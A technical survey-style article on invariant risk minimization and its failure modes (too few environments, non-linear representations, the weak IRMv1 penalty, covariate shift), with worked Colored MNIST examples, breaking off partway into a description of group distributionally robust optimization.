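# Alternatives to invariant risk minimization and whether they fail in the same ways

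## Learning from several environments and the idea of invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) trains a machine-learning model on data from several sources, such as different hospitals, countries or cameras, so that its predictions rest only on patterns that hold in all of them. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) to address a common weakness of trained models. A model learns whatever predicts the right answer in its training data, including patterns that come only from how people gathered the data, and its accuracy can collapse where those patterns no longer hold.

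IRM often fails, and Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge on their paper's web page that making the idea work at scale "remains a thorny problem". Researchers have since proposed many alternatives that also use differences between data sources to identify stable patterns. Wang, He and Cui (2026) point out in *From Objectives to What Models Learn* that methods built on this principle can behave very differently, in ways that are hard to predict from their formulas.

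### Why average error rewards the background

Arjovsky and colleagues introduce the problem with a thought experiment. Someone trains a neural network to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. The network does well on its training pictures but misclassifies an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach, because it has learned to associate green landscapes with cows and beige ones with camels.

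Training adjusts the network to lower its average error over all the examples, and using the background is an easy way to do that. Green is easy to distinguish from beige, while the shape of a cow varies with pose, distance and light. If only a few cows in a thousand stand on sand, getting all of them wrong barely raises the average error. Even a network that can recognize the animal's shape can lower its error by also using the background, which helps whenever the shape is unclear.

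The cow on the beach example comes from real photographs that Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran through a commercial recognition service in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For cows by the sea, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow". A handful of pictures is weak evidence, but the researchers also trained a classifier on pictures from motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the American Southwest and tested it on the same kinds of animal at familiar and new camera locations. It erred on 19% of the pictures from familiar locations and 41% of those from new ones. The mix of species was similar in both, so it probably does not explain the gap. Lighting and camera type also vary between locations, however, so the experiment does not show that scenery accounts for the whole gap.

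Much larger models trained on much more varied data have the same weakness to some degree. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 15 then-current vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on scenes with a misleading object or setting, such as an umbrella held up in sunshine when the question is about the weather. OpenAI's o3 answered 85% of ordinary questions correctly and 50% of the synthetic misleading ones. The gap is a poor guide to how common such errors are, because the researchers started with questions that another model, GPT-4o, had got wrong and kept only those where the misleading feature demonstrably hurt at least one of three models. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces such errors to training data in which objects repeatedly appear in their usual scenes.

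### Environments, risk and the worst case

The information that would separate the animal from its background is often available at first, but standard practice discards it by mixing all the examples at random before splitting them into training and test sets. Suppose instead that we record the country each photograph came from, and that 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another. Grass is linked to cows in both countries, but the strength of that link varies, while the link between a cow's shape and the label "cow" stays the same.

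An *environment* is a labelled subset of the data collected under one set of conditions; much of the literature says *domain*. Formally, environment $e$ has its own joint distribution $P^e(X,Y)$ of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. The *risk* of a model $f$ in that environment is its expected loss there,

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P^e}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big],$$

where the loss $\ell$ scores how far a prediction lies from the label. *Empirical risk minimization* (ERM) is ordinary training: pool the data from all environments and minimize the average loss over the pool. It is a sound procedure when future data follow the same distribution as the pool.

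A *feature* is any property of the input that a model can compute. An *invariant feature* has the same relation to the label in every environment. A *spurious feature* really does predict the label in the training data, where cows stand on grass, but its relation to the label can change or reverse in other environments. Most of the methods below split a model into two parts, $f = w\circ\Phi$. The *representation* $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and the last layer $w$, also called the classifier, predicts the label from them, so $w$ cannot use the background if $\Phi$ drops it.

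The aim is *domain generalization*, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, describe as learning from several training environments a predictor that performs well in an unseen one. The survey *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) contrasts this with domain adaptation, where the method also has data, usually unlabelled, from the environment where the model will work. Arjovsky and colleagues state the aim as a worst case over a large set of environments $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$, of which the training environments $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ are a small part:

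$$\min_f \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f).$$

Nobody can compute this maximum, since there is no data from most of the environments. The set of environments also has to be limited, because no predictor would be any good if the relation between label and input could change in every respect. Every method for domain generalization therefore assumes that something stays fixed between training and test, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stress that methods differ in what they assume is fixed.

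A small regression problem from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how ERM goes wrong in numbers. A cause $X_1$ produces an outcome $Y$, which in turn produces an effect $X_2$:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. A linear model that predicts $Y$ from $X_1$ alone has coefficient 1 in both. The best linear model that uses both variables puts weight $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on the cause and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on the effect. These weights are 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Pooling equal amounts of data gives the solution for $\sigma^2=15$, with weights of about 0.06 and 0.94.

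So ERM puts nearly all its weight on the effect, $X_2$. This works well on the training data because $X_2$ predicts $Y$ far better than $X_1$ does. But suppose that in a new environment something fixes $X_2$ at one million. The ERM prediction is then off by roughly 940,000, while the prediction from $X_1$ is as good as before. The weights had already shifted between the training environments, which was a warning sign.

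IRM grew out of invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) present in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. The method relies on the fact that the distribution of an outcome given all its direct causes stays the same when conditions change elsewhere. It searches for subsets of the measured variables given which the outcome has the same distribution in every environment. IRM applies a similar test to a learned representation, because the pixels of a photograph are poor candidates for causes. It compares only the average outcome given that representation, so the amount of noise may differ between environments.

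### The IRM objective

Arjovsky and colleagues look for a representation on which one and the same last layer is the best possible in every training environment. Among the representations that allow this, they want the one that predicts best:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}.$$

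The sum on the left is ERM's objective, with each environment counted equally. IRM adds the constraint that, with the representation held fixed, retraining the last layer on any one environment alone cannot lower the risk in that environment.

It may not be obvious why this has anything to do with stable features. Fix a representation and suppose the loss is squared error. For each value $z$ that the representation can take, the last layer outputs a single number $w(z)$. The number that minimizes the expected squared error over the examples of environment $e$ with $\Phi(X)=z$ is their mean label, $\mathbb{E}^e[Y\mid\Phi(X)=z]$. A last layer is therefore optimal in environment $e$ exactly when it outputs that mean at every $z$ that occurs there. For one last layer to be optimal in two environments $e$ and $e'$, the means have to match:

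$$\mathbb{E}^{e}[Y\mid\Phi(X)=z]=\mathbb{E}^{e'}[Y\mid\Phi(X)=z]\quad\text{for every } z \text{ that occurs in both.}$$

The converse also holds, because if the means match, the function that outputs them is optimal in both environments. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* and extend the proof to the logistic loss, a standard loss for classification. For that loss, the best output is the logarithm of the odds of the two labels, which can be computed from the mean label and vice versa.

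With two classes, the IRM constraint requires that a given value of the representation correspond to the same probability of "cow" in every environment. If the representation includes the background, the probability of "cow" given a green background differs between the two countries, which violates the constraint.

The condition does not constrain values of $z$ that occur in only one environment. It also does not ensure that the representation is useful, because a representation that discards the whole input satisfies it whenever the labels have the same mean in every environment. The objective includes the risk term to rule out such uninformative representations.

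### From the constraint to a gradient penalty

The objective has two levels. Each environment's constraint contains its own minimization, and every change to the representation changes all of these minimizations. Solving this is impractical for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraints with a penalty that ordinary gradient-based training can handle. They call this version IRMv1, and it is the one people usually run.

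One natural penalty, the distance between the shared last layer and the best last layer for each environment, can push training away from the ideal solution, as the regression problem above shows. Let the representation be $(X_1, cX_2)$, where $c$ controls how much of the spurious variable gets through, and let the shared last layer put weight 1 on the first component and 0 on the second. The ideal value of $c$ is zero. But for any small non-zero $c$, a last layer fitted to one environment can undo the shrinking with a weight proportional to $1/c$. The distance therefore grows without limit as $c$ approaches zero, then drops to zero at $c = 0$, so gradient descent moves $c$ away from zero.

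The remedy is to measure how far the shared last layer is from satisfying the equations that define a least-squares solution, without solving them. In the example, this penalty is $c^2\sigma^4$ per environment, which is smooth in $c$ and smallest at the correct value, $c = 0$.

One loophole remains. Halving the representation and doubling the last layer leaves every prediction as it was but cuts this new penalty to a quarter, so a model could make the penalty vanish by rescaling alone. Arjovsky and colleagues close the loophole by fixing the last layer and training only the representation. They also prove that for linear models the fixed last layer can be the single number 1, in which case $\Phi$ outputs the prediction directly. The penalty is then the squared gradient of each environment's risk with respect to that number:

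$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

The number $w$ stays fixed during training and is used only to test whether rescaling the model's outputs would lower the risk. If multiplying them all by a factor slightly above 1 would lower the risk in some environment, the outputs are too small in magnitude there, and if a factor slightly below 1 would, they are too large. The penalty is zero only when neither change helps in any training environment. For half the squared error, the gradient with respect to $w$ is $\mathbb{E}^e[(\Phi(X)-Y)\,\Phi(X)]$, which takes one pass over the data to estimate.

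When the weight $\lambda$ is 0, IRMv1 is ERM, and as $\lambda$ grows, the scaling condition becomes a hard constraint. This condition is weaker than the full IRM constraint. Kamath and colleagues show that every predictor that meets the full constraint also meets the scaling condition, but a predictor can sometimes meet the scaling condition without meeting the full constraint, and one of IRM's failures involves such predictors.

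### Colored MNIST

The standard test case for IRM and its alternatives is a toy problem that Arjovsky and colleagues made from MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. They label digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flip a random 25% of the labels. They then colour each image red or green, with red corresponding to label 1 and green to label 0. The colour matches the final label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

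The order of these steps matters because the colour is based on the final label, after any flips, and so carries information about the label that the digit's shape does not. A classifier that recognises every digit correctly still predicts the wrong label for a quarter of the images. The table gives the error rates of two simple rules, one that predicts from the digit's shape and one from its colour.

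| Rule | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Training average | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Colour | 10% | 20% | 15% | 90% |

ERM minimizes the average error over the training data, where colour is ten percentage points more accurate than shape. Combining the two features does not improve on colour alone. They point to different labels in 32.5% of the pooled training images, with colour correct in 21.25% of all images and shape in 11.25%. The most accurate rule therefore follows colour when the two disagree, and when they agree, both give the same prediction.

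Kamath and colleagues calculate this exactly by reducing each image to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, with labels and features coded as $+1$ or $-1$. With squared loss, the ERM predictor outputs 0.89 when both bits are positive and $-0.31$ when shape is positive and colour negative. Shape affects the size of the output, but the sign always matches the colour. In the test environment, the predictor is wrong 90% of the time and its risk, defined as half the mean squared error, is 0.985, compared with 0.5 for a predictor that always outputs zero.

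The IRM constraint excludes colour. Among images of digits from 5 to 9, the label is 1 with probability 0.75 in all three environments. Among red images, it is 1 with probability 0.9 in one training environment and 0.8 in the other, so no single last layer that uses colour can be optimal in both. In the two-bit version, Kamath and colleagues prove that only two predictors satisfy the full constraint: one that always outputs zero and one that uses shape alone. The shape predictor has the lower risk, 0.375, so two training environments are enough for IRM to select it.

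The gradient penalty also favours the shape predictor, provided $\lambda$ is large. The colour predictor outputs 0.7 times the colour bit, the best multiple on the pooled data. The mean product of colour and label is 0.8 where they agree 90% of the time and 0.6 where they agree 80% of the time. The gradients are therefore $0.7^2-0.7\times0.8=-0.07$ and $0.7^2-0.7\times0.6=+0.07$, which means the predictor's outputs are too small in the first environment and too large in the second. The shape predictor outputs 0.5 times the shape bit, and its gradient is $0.5^2-0.5\times0.5=0$ in both. Summed over the two environments, the colour predictor has a risk of 0.51 and a squared gradient of 0.0098, while the shape predictor has a risk of 0.75 and no penalty. The shape predictor therefore has the lower IRMv1 objective of the two only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 24. Trained networks behave roughly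 in line with this arithmetic.

Colored MNIST is unusual because the relation between input and label changes across environments, and results on it should be interpreted with that in mind. A red 7, for example, usually has label 1 in training but is more likely to have label 0 at test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observe that in the other image datasets they test on, a change of environment alters how the images look but probably not which label belongs to a given image. A change in the inputs that leaves this relation fixed is called *covariate shift*.

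The same design also works on text. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, planted spurious features in book reviews, news articles and film descriptions, varied their strength between two training environments and reversed them at test. IRMv1 was 7 to 58 percentage points more accurate than ERM at test in all nine set-ups, but 2 to 12 points less accurate on data like the training data. They also tested a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession in online biographies, after resampling the data so that its strength differed between environments and reversed at test. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43% to 79%.

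These conditions are favourable because the researchers knew the spurious feature, built the environments to expose it, and trained only a single linear layer on top of a fixed language model. They also varied the gap in the spurious feature's strength between the two training environments. IRMv1 benefited even from small gaps and tended to do better as the gap widened. With no gap, the ERM predictor is already optimal in both environments, so the constraint excludes nothing and IRM reduces to ERM.

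## How invariant risk minimization fails

IRM can separate shape from colour on Colored MNIST because the two training environments differ only in how reliably colour predicts the label. In other settings, IRM can fail for several unrelated reasons, which any alternative must also address. There may be too few environments to expose every spurious feature. A flexible representation may satisfy the constraint on the training data but not on other data. The gradient penalty in IRMv1 may allow predictors that the full constraint excludes, and it stops constraining the predictor when a network fits the training data perfectly. Under some shifts, even the full constraint excludes no predictors.

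### Too few environments

Suppose each Colored MNIST image also has a red or green border that, like the digit's colour, follows the final label with some noise. In one training environment, the digit's colour agrees with the label 90% of the time and the border 80%. In the other, these rates are swapped. The digit's colour, its shape and the border are independent given the label.

The IRM constraint excludes a representation that uses only the colour or only the border, because each cue's relation to the label differs between the environments. But a representation can also count how many of the two cues are red. The table gives the share of images in which both cues, one cue or neither points to the correct label. It includes a test environment in which each cue agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

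| Cues that point to the correct label | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 72% | 72% | 1% |
| One | 26% | 26% | 18% |
| Neither | 2% | 2% | 81% |

The two training columns are identical. In both environments, when both cues are red, the label is 1 with probability 0.72/0.74 = 0.973, and when only one is red, the two labels are equally likely. The number of red cues therefore satisfies the IRM constraint exactly. A rule that predicts the label from this number, and guesses when only one cue is red, errs on 15% of the training images, compared with 25% for a rule based on shape. On the test images, the rule based on the number of red cues errs 90% of the time.

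A representation that holds both the count and the shape also satisfies the constraint. Its best last layer follows the cues when they agree and the shape when they disagree, which gives an error of 8.5% in training and 85.5% at test. With these two environments, this predictor is the solution to both IRM and ERM. ERM arrives at it because the colour and the border are equally reliable over the pooled data, so they cancel out when they disagree.

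In a third environment where both cues agree with the label 90% of the time, two red cues would mean label 1 with probability 0.988 instead of 0.973. No single last layer that used the count could then be optimal in all three environments.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a general result of this kind for a model with normally distributed features:

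$$Y=\pm 1,\qquad C\sim\mathcal{N}(Y\mu_C,\ \sigma_C^2 I),\qquad S\sim\mathcal{N}(Y\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I),\qquad X=g(C,S).$$

$C$ holds the invariant features, whose mean and variance are the same in every environment, and $S$ holds $d$ spurious features, whose mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ depend on the environment $e$. The learner sees only $X$, which mixes the two through a function $g$ that loses no information, so they can be separated in principle. There are $E$ training environments with unlimited data from each, so any failure comes from the objective rather than a shortage of examples.

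Their Theorem 5.1 covers the case where $g$ and the representation are both linear. If $E>d$, then apart from degenerate cases, every representation that satisfies the IRM constraint with a nonzero last layer ignores $S$. If $E\le d$ and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some representation that uses $S$ also satisfies the constraint and has a lower risk than the best predictor based on $C$ alone. Under these conditions, the invariant predictor minimizes IRM's objective if and only if there are more environments than spurious dimensions.

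The proof for $E\le d$ constructs a counterpart of the count. Combine the spurious features into one number, $\hat s=a^\top S$, where the weight vector $a$ has length 1. In environment $e$ this number has mean $Y a^\top\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$. If the two labels are equally common, the log-odds of the label are

$$\log\frac{P^e(Y=1\mid\hat s)}{P^e(Y=-1\mid\hat s)}=\frac{2\,a^\top\mu_e}{\sigma_e^2}\,\hat s.$$

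If the ratio $a^\top\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$ is the same in every environment, so is the best last layer. Setting this ratio to a constant gives one linear equation per environment for the $d$ weights in $a$, and the equations have a solution if there are at most $d$ environments. A predictor that uses both $\hat s$ and $C$ has more information than one that uses only $C$, so its risk is lower.

For example, suppose two spurious features have variance 1 and means $(3,1)$ in one environment and $(1,2)$ in the other. Weights proportional to $(1,2)$ give $\hat s$ a mean of $\sqrt5$ times the label in both. Because the variances are equal, choosing the weights amounts to drawing a line through the two means. A third environment's mean rarely falls on that line, so adding one usually rules the combination out.

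By Theorem 5.3, when $E\le d$, a predictor that uses only the spurious features can satisfy the constraint and make fewer errors than the invariant predictor. If the labels are equally common, it makes fewer errors in every environment where $\hat s$ has a higher ratio of mean to standard deviation than the invariant features. In the example, $\hat s$ has a ratio of $\sqrt5$, or about 2.24, which gives an error of 1.3%. Invariant features with a ratio of 1 would give 16%. If a new environment reverses the spurious means, this predictor errs on 98.7% of examples.

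Rosenfeld and colleagues used simulations to estimate how many environments it takes before this purely spurious predictor loses its advantage. With randomly drawn means and unit variance, it took roughly the number of spurious dimensions minus the number of invariant ones, or about 90 environments for 100 spurious and 10 invariant dimensions.

They also ran IRM on data from the linear model with three invariant and six spurious dimensions. The invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy and the spurious ones 99.8%. With fewer than six environments, IRM performed much like ERM and failed badly once the spurious correlations reversed. With seven or more, it came close to the invariant predictor. With exactly six, it occasionally found the invariant predictor. They conjecture that the spurious solution, though it scores better, is a single point in this case, which the optimizer tends to miss.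 Training was unstable throughout and often collapsed to the ERM solution unless they tuned the penalty weight and the learning rate carefully.

How much this threshold matters depends on how many spurious dimensions real data have. Arjovsky and colleagues had proved that, for linear regression, a number of environments proportional to the number of input dimensions is enough. They called this bound pessimistic because two environments often sufficed in their experiments. But Colored MNIST has only one spurious feature, and so does each of the planted text problems on which Grunenwald and colleagues found that IRMv1 beat ERM. With two environments and one spurious feature, success is expected under the theorem. These results are therefore poor evidence about photographs, in which background, lighting, camera and framing may all vary at once.

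Kamath and colleagues reach a more positive result for inputs that take finitely many values. Suppose a set of parameters defines each environment and all probabilities are analytic functions of those parameters, a strong form of smoothness. Then almost any two environments are enough to identify the predictors that satisfy the full constraint in every environment. Continuity alone is not enough, because the relation between features and label could reverse outside the range of the training environments.

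The colour-and-border example is one of the rare exceptions to this result, since the count matches only because the rates in the two environments are exact mirror images. If the border agreed with the label 89% of the time in the second environment instead of 90%, the probability of label 1 given two red cues would be 0.970 there and 0.973 in the first environment, so the count would violate the constraint. This would help little in practice, because it would take roughly 35,000 images from each environment to tell such a difference from chance. The Gaussian model needs no coincidence for an exact match, because the weights can take any value.

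The environments therefore have to be different enough as well as numerous enough. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for one type of shift, the number of examples needed from each environment grows with the inverse square of a measure of how much the environments differ, so halving that measure quadruples the number of examples. The paper also constructs problems in which an exhaustive search could find the invariant feature from a moderate amount of data but no efficient algorithm can, provided that a related problem in sparse recovery is as hard as the paper assumes. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) proves that IRM can still fail under an additional assumption about the structure of the data that lets a different method succeed with far fewer environments.

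### Non-linear representations

Arjovsky and colleagues offer no guarantee for the non-linear case, which includes images, since an image is not a linear mixture of the features that matter. In the linear model, each new environment removes one degree of freedom from the representation until only the invariant features remain. Rosenfeld and colleagues show in Theorem 6.1 that this counting argument fails when the representation can be any function.

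Their proof constructs a predictor that ignores the spurious features of some inputs and uses those of others. In high dimensions, nearly all samples from a normal distribution lie at about the same distance from its mean, here roughly $\sigma_e\sqrt d$. Two balls of slightly larger radius, one around $\mu_e$ and one around $-\mu_e$ for the opposite label, therefore contain almost all the spurious features that occur in environment $e$. If an input's spurious features fall inside one of these balls, the representation outputs the invariant features and sets the spurious ones to zero. Otherwise it outputs both. The last layer is the one that ERM would learn from the full set of features.

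Inside the balls this predictor is identical to the invariant predictor. For variance 1 and balls of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d}$, with $\epsilon>1$, the fraction of training inputs outside them is at most

$$p_\epsilon=\exp\!\big(-d\,\min(\epsilon-1,\,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big).$$

With 1,000 spurious dimensions and $\epsilon=1.5$, $p_\epsilon$ is about 3 in 100 trillion. The gradient penalty is on the order of $p_\epsilon^2$, up to a factor that depends on $d$ and the size of the means, so it is negligible. This is true even though Rosenfeld and colleagues use a stricter penalty than IRMv1, taking the gradient with respect to every weight of the last layer instead of one overall scale.

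If a new environment's mean lies far from all the training means and their opposites, almost all its inputs fall outside the balls, where the predictor is identical to ERM's. If the spurious correlations are also strongly reversed in the new environment, and the ERM classifier works reasonably well in each training environment, the predictor's error exceeds 97.5% minus a small correction for inputs that still land inside a ball. The required distance is not extreme, since it is of order $\sqrt d$, as is the typical distance between two means drawn at random from the same normal distribution.

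Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ERM in the non-linear case. The training environments would have to cover the space of possible environments to determine the predictor's behaviour everywhere, and ERM would then generalize just as well. Because the construction barely depends on the form of the penalty, they extend it, along with the linear results, to other objectives. One of these is variance risk extrapolation (V-REx), which penalizes differences in risk between environments.

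That conclusion is stronger than the theorem, which establishes that a bad predictor exists and that its penalized objective is close to the invariant predictor's, but not that training finds it. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that the bad predictor will often have the better objective, because ERM has lower risk than the invariant predictor on the inputs outside the balls. But those inputs hardly ever occur. In the example with 1,000 dimensions, a training set of a billion images would almost certainly contain none, so the two predictors would give the same outputs on it and have the same objective. Which one a network learns would then depend on its architecture, starting weights and optimizer, and it is hard to see why these should produce a switch outside the balls that does not improve the training objective.

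Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction is also limited by its reliance on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation in effect memorize where each one lies. If the same combinations of spurious features occurred in several environments with different relations to the label, the predictor could not isolate the environments this way. In the slides for a talk on their results, Rosenfeld and colleagues ask whether limiting the complexity of the representation might allow IRM to improve on ERM.

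The theorem is still a serious objection to any claim that a low penalty guarantees good behaviour in distant environments. But it doesn't show which features networks learn in practice, and the evidence on that question points to a more mundane problem. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed a two-layer convolutional network trained on data with one invariant and one spurious feature. ERM learned both features at once, and learned the spurious one faster when its correlation with the label was stronger. IRMv1 with a heavy penalty learned no useful features when started from random weights. When applied after a period of ERM training, however, it strengthened the invariant feature and suppressed the spurious one.

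On Colored MNIST, too, Chen and colleagues found that the results of IRMv1 and similar methods depended heavily on how long ERM had run first. If ERM had learned an invariant feature poorly, the later training rarely fixed this. These findings suggest that IRMv1 can fail because the network never learned the features it needs. They do not refute Theorem 6.1, because the simulations used a network with a linear activation function, which could not represent the switch.

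### A penalty weaker than the constraint

IRMv1 requires only that rescaling a predictor's outputs would not lower its risk in any training environment. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), Arjovsky's doctoral thesis, acknowledges that some non-invariant predictors pass this test, and leaves open whether the risk term would rule them all out. In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, the risk term fails to rule out one such predictor.

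Kamath and colleagues change the noise rates so that shape is the stronger feature. Shape now disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment. Colour disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% at test. With labels and features coded as $\pm1$, consider predictors of the form $w_1X_1+w_2X_2$, where $X_1$ is shape and $X_2$ is colour. For squared loss, the scaling condition holds in an environment when the mean squared output equals the mean product of output and label:

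$$w_1^2+w_2^2+2w_1w_2\,ab_e=w_1a+w_2b_e.$$

Here $a=0.8$ is the mean product of shape and label, and $b_e$ is the mean product of colour and label, which is 0.6 in one training environment and 0.5 in the other. Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's leaves $2w_1w_2a=w_2$. One way to satisfy this is $w_2=0$, which yields the shape predictor and the predictor that always outputs zero. The other is $w_1=1/(2a)=0.625$, and substituting it back gives

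$$w_2=\pm\sqrt{\tfrac12-\tfrac1{4a^2}}\approx\pm0.33.$$

These two extra predictors use colour, but they satisfy the scaling condition for every value of $b_e$, so adding more environments of this type can never exclude them.

The full constraint does exclude them. For example, the predictor with positive $w_2$ outputs 0.29 for an image whose shape bit is positive and whose colour bit is negative, but the mean label of such images is 0.38 in one training environment and 0.50 in the other. The output is too small for these images and slightly too large for images in which both bits are positive. A single scaling factor cannot correct both errors, and their contributions to the gradient cancel exactly.

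The next table compares the predictors that each objective selects. Risk is half the mean squared error.

| Objective | Output, both bits positive | Output, shape positive and colour negative | Risk, training environment 1 | Risk, training environment 2 | Risk at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large $\lambda$ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

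IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does, and its reliance grows as $\lambda$ increases. Extra training environments do not change the selection as long as colour disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time in each. All three predictors still agree on the class of every image, because the sign of the output always follows shape. The error rate therefore stays at 10%, and the harm in this example is misplaced confidence.

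The formula for $w_2$ also explains why the problem does not appear in the original Colored MNIST. The expression under the root is positive only if $a^2>\tfrac12$, so shape must disagree with the label less than about 14.6% of the time (or more than 85.4%). In the original problem the rate is 25%. For the logistic loss, Kamath and colleagues find the same failure when the rate is below 7.7%. The failure therefore occurs when the invariant feature is highly reliable, which is presumably common in real tasks.

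The failure is milder in trained networks. Kamath and colleagues trained 100 small networks with random settings on images with the new noise rates. IRMv1 had about the same test loss as ERM, though it had clearly done better on the original Colored MNIST. Its disadvantage was clearer when they fed shape and colour into separate branches of the network, which is closer to the two-bit calculation.

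Even when the penalty works, its weight $\lambda$ is hard to choose without data from the test environment. Arjovsky and colleagues selected the settings for their IRMv1 network partly by its test accuracy. When Kamath and colleagues instead selected the run with the lowest training objective on the original Colored MNIST, that run had a higher test loss than always predicting zero. Wang and colleagues add that a model's use of a spurious feature need not fall steadily as $\lambda$ rises.

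A large $\lambda$ can also reduce accuracy. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted actors' names into film reviews so that one name usually accompanied praise and another criticism. When the names became misleading, ERM's accuracy dropped from 76% to 57%, while IRMv1's, with $\lambda=100$, dropped only from 72% to 67%. But ERM averaged 74% across reviews with no inserted name, helpful names and misleading names, while IRMv1 averaged 70%. With $\lambda=10$, IRMv1 matched ERM's average but removed only part of the dependence on the names.

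Sampling noise is a further reason not to enforce the condition exactly. In one calculation by Kamath and colleagues, shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time in all three environments, while colour disagrees 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. The exact scaling condition selects the shape predictor. When they shifted these rates by half a percentage point or less, as random sampling might, the condition instead selected the predictor that always outputs zero. IRMv1 with a moderate $\lambda$ tolerates such noise, so $\lambda$ has to be large enough to exclude colour but small enough to allow for chance differences between finite samples.

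### The wrong invariant predictor, perfect fit and covariate shift

Several predictors may satisfy the full constraint in every environment, and IRM then selects the one with the lowest training risk, which may not perform best in other environments. Kamath and colleagues construct a problem with two features, each of which has a fixed relation to the label when used alone. The first is equally informative in every environment. The second takes the value 0, which gives no information about the label, more often in some environments than in others. If the second feature is informative unusually often in the training environments, IRM selects the predictor that uses it. In the worst environments that feature is almost always 0, and the predictor is no better than one that ignores the input. More training environments of the same kind would not help, because the predictors based on each feature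 are both invariant in IRM's sense.

The penalty also vanishes under interpolation, when a network fits every training example. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) proves that, under a smoothness condition, a low enough training risk forces IRMv1's penalty to be small too, regardless of which features the network uses to fit the data.

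Finally, IRM offers no advantage over ERM under pure covariate shift. In that case, a representation that keeps the whole input satisfies the invariance constraint, and the ERM solution is already optimal in every environment.

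## Group distributionally robust optimization

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the highest risk over predefined groups of training examples. It has no invariance constraint, and therefore no gradient penalty that fails to exclude some non-invariant predictors. ERM can leave errors on pictures of cows standing on sand because these pictures are rare and add little to the average risk. If they form their own group, group DRO reduces their risk whenever it is the highest, however few of them there are.

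Whether group DRO removes a spurious feature depends almost entirely on the choice of groups. It favours a classifier based on colour over one based on shape when the groups are the two Colored MNIST environments, but favours the shape classifier when the groups are combinations of colour and label.

### The objective and the algorithm

Distributionally robust optimization in general minimizes the worst expected loss over a set of distributions that the test data might follow. If that set contains everything within some distance of the training distribution, the model may end up preparing for implausible cases. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use prior knowledge of the spurious feature to choose a more realistic set. They divide the training data into $m$ groups and allow for every mixture of them. If $R_g(\theta)$ is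 the risk on group $g$ of a model with parameters $\theta$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g=1}^m q_g R_g(\theta)\;=\;\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ R_g(\theta),$$

where the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and sum to 1.

The two sides are equal because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when the corresponding group has all the weight. So a model whose worst group has a risk of 0.3 has a risk of at most 0.3 on any test set that mixes the same groups, in any proportions. The guarantee does not hold if the test examples within a group look different from those in training. The method needs a group label for every example during training but not at test time.

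An obvious algorithm would find the worst group at each step and train on it. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier method of this kind unstable, so theirs adjusts the group weights gradually. Each step has three parts:

1. Choose a group $g$ at random, all groups being equally likely, and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q\,\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the model's loss on the example and $\eta_q$ is a small step size. Then rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
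3. Take an ordinary gradient step on the example, multiplied by $q_g$.

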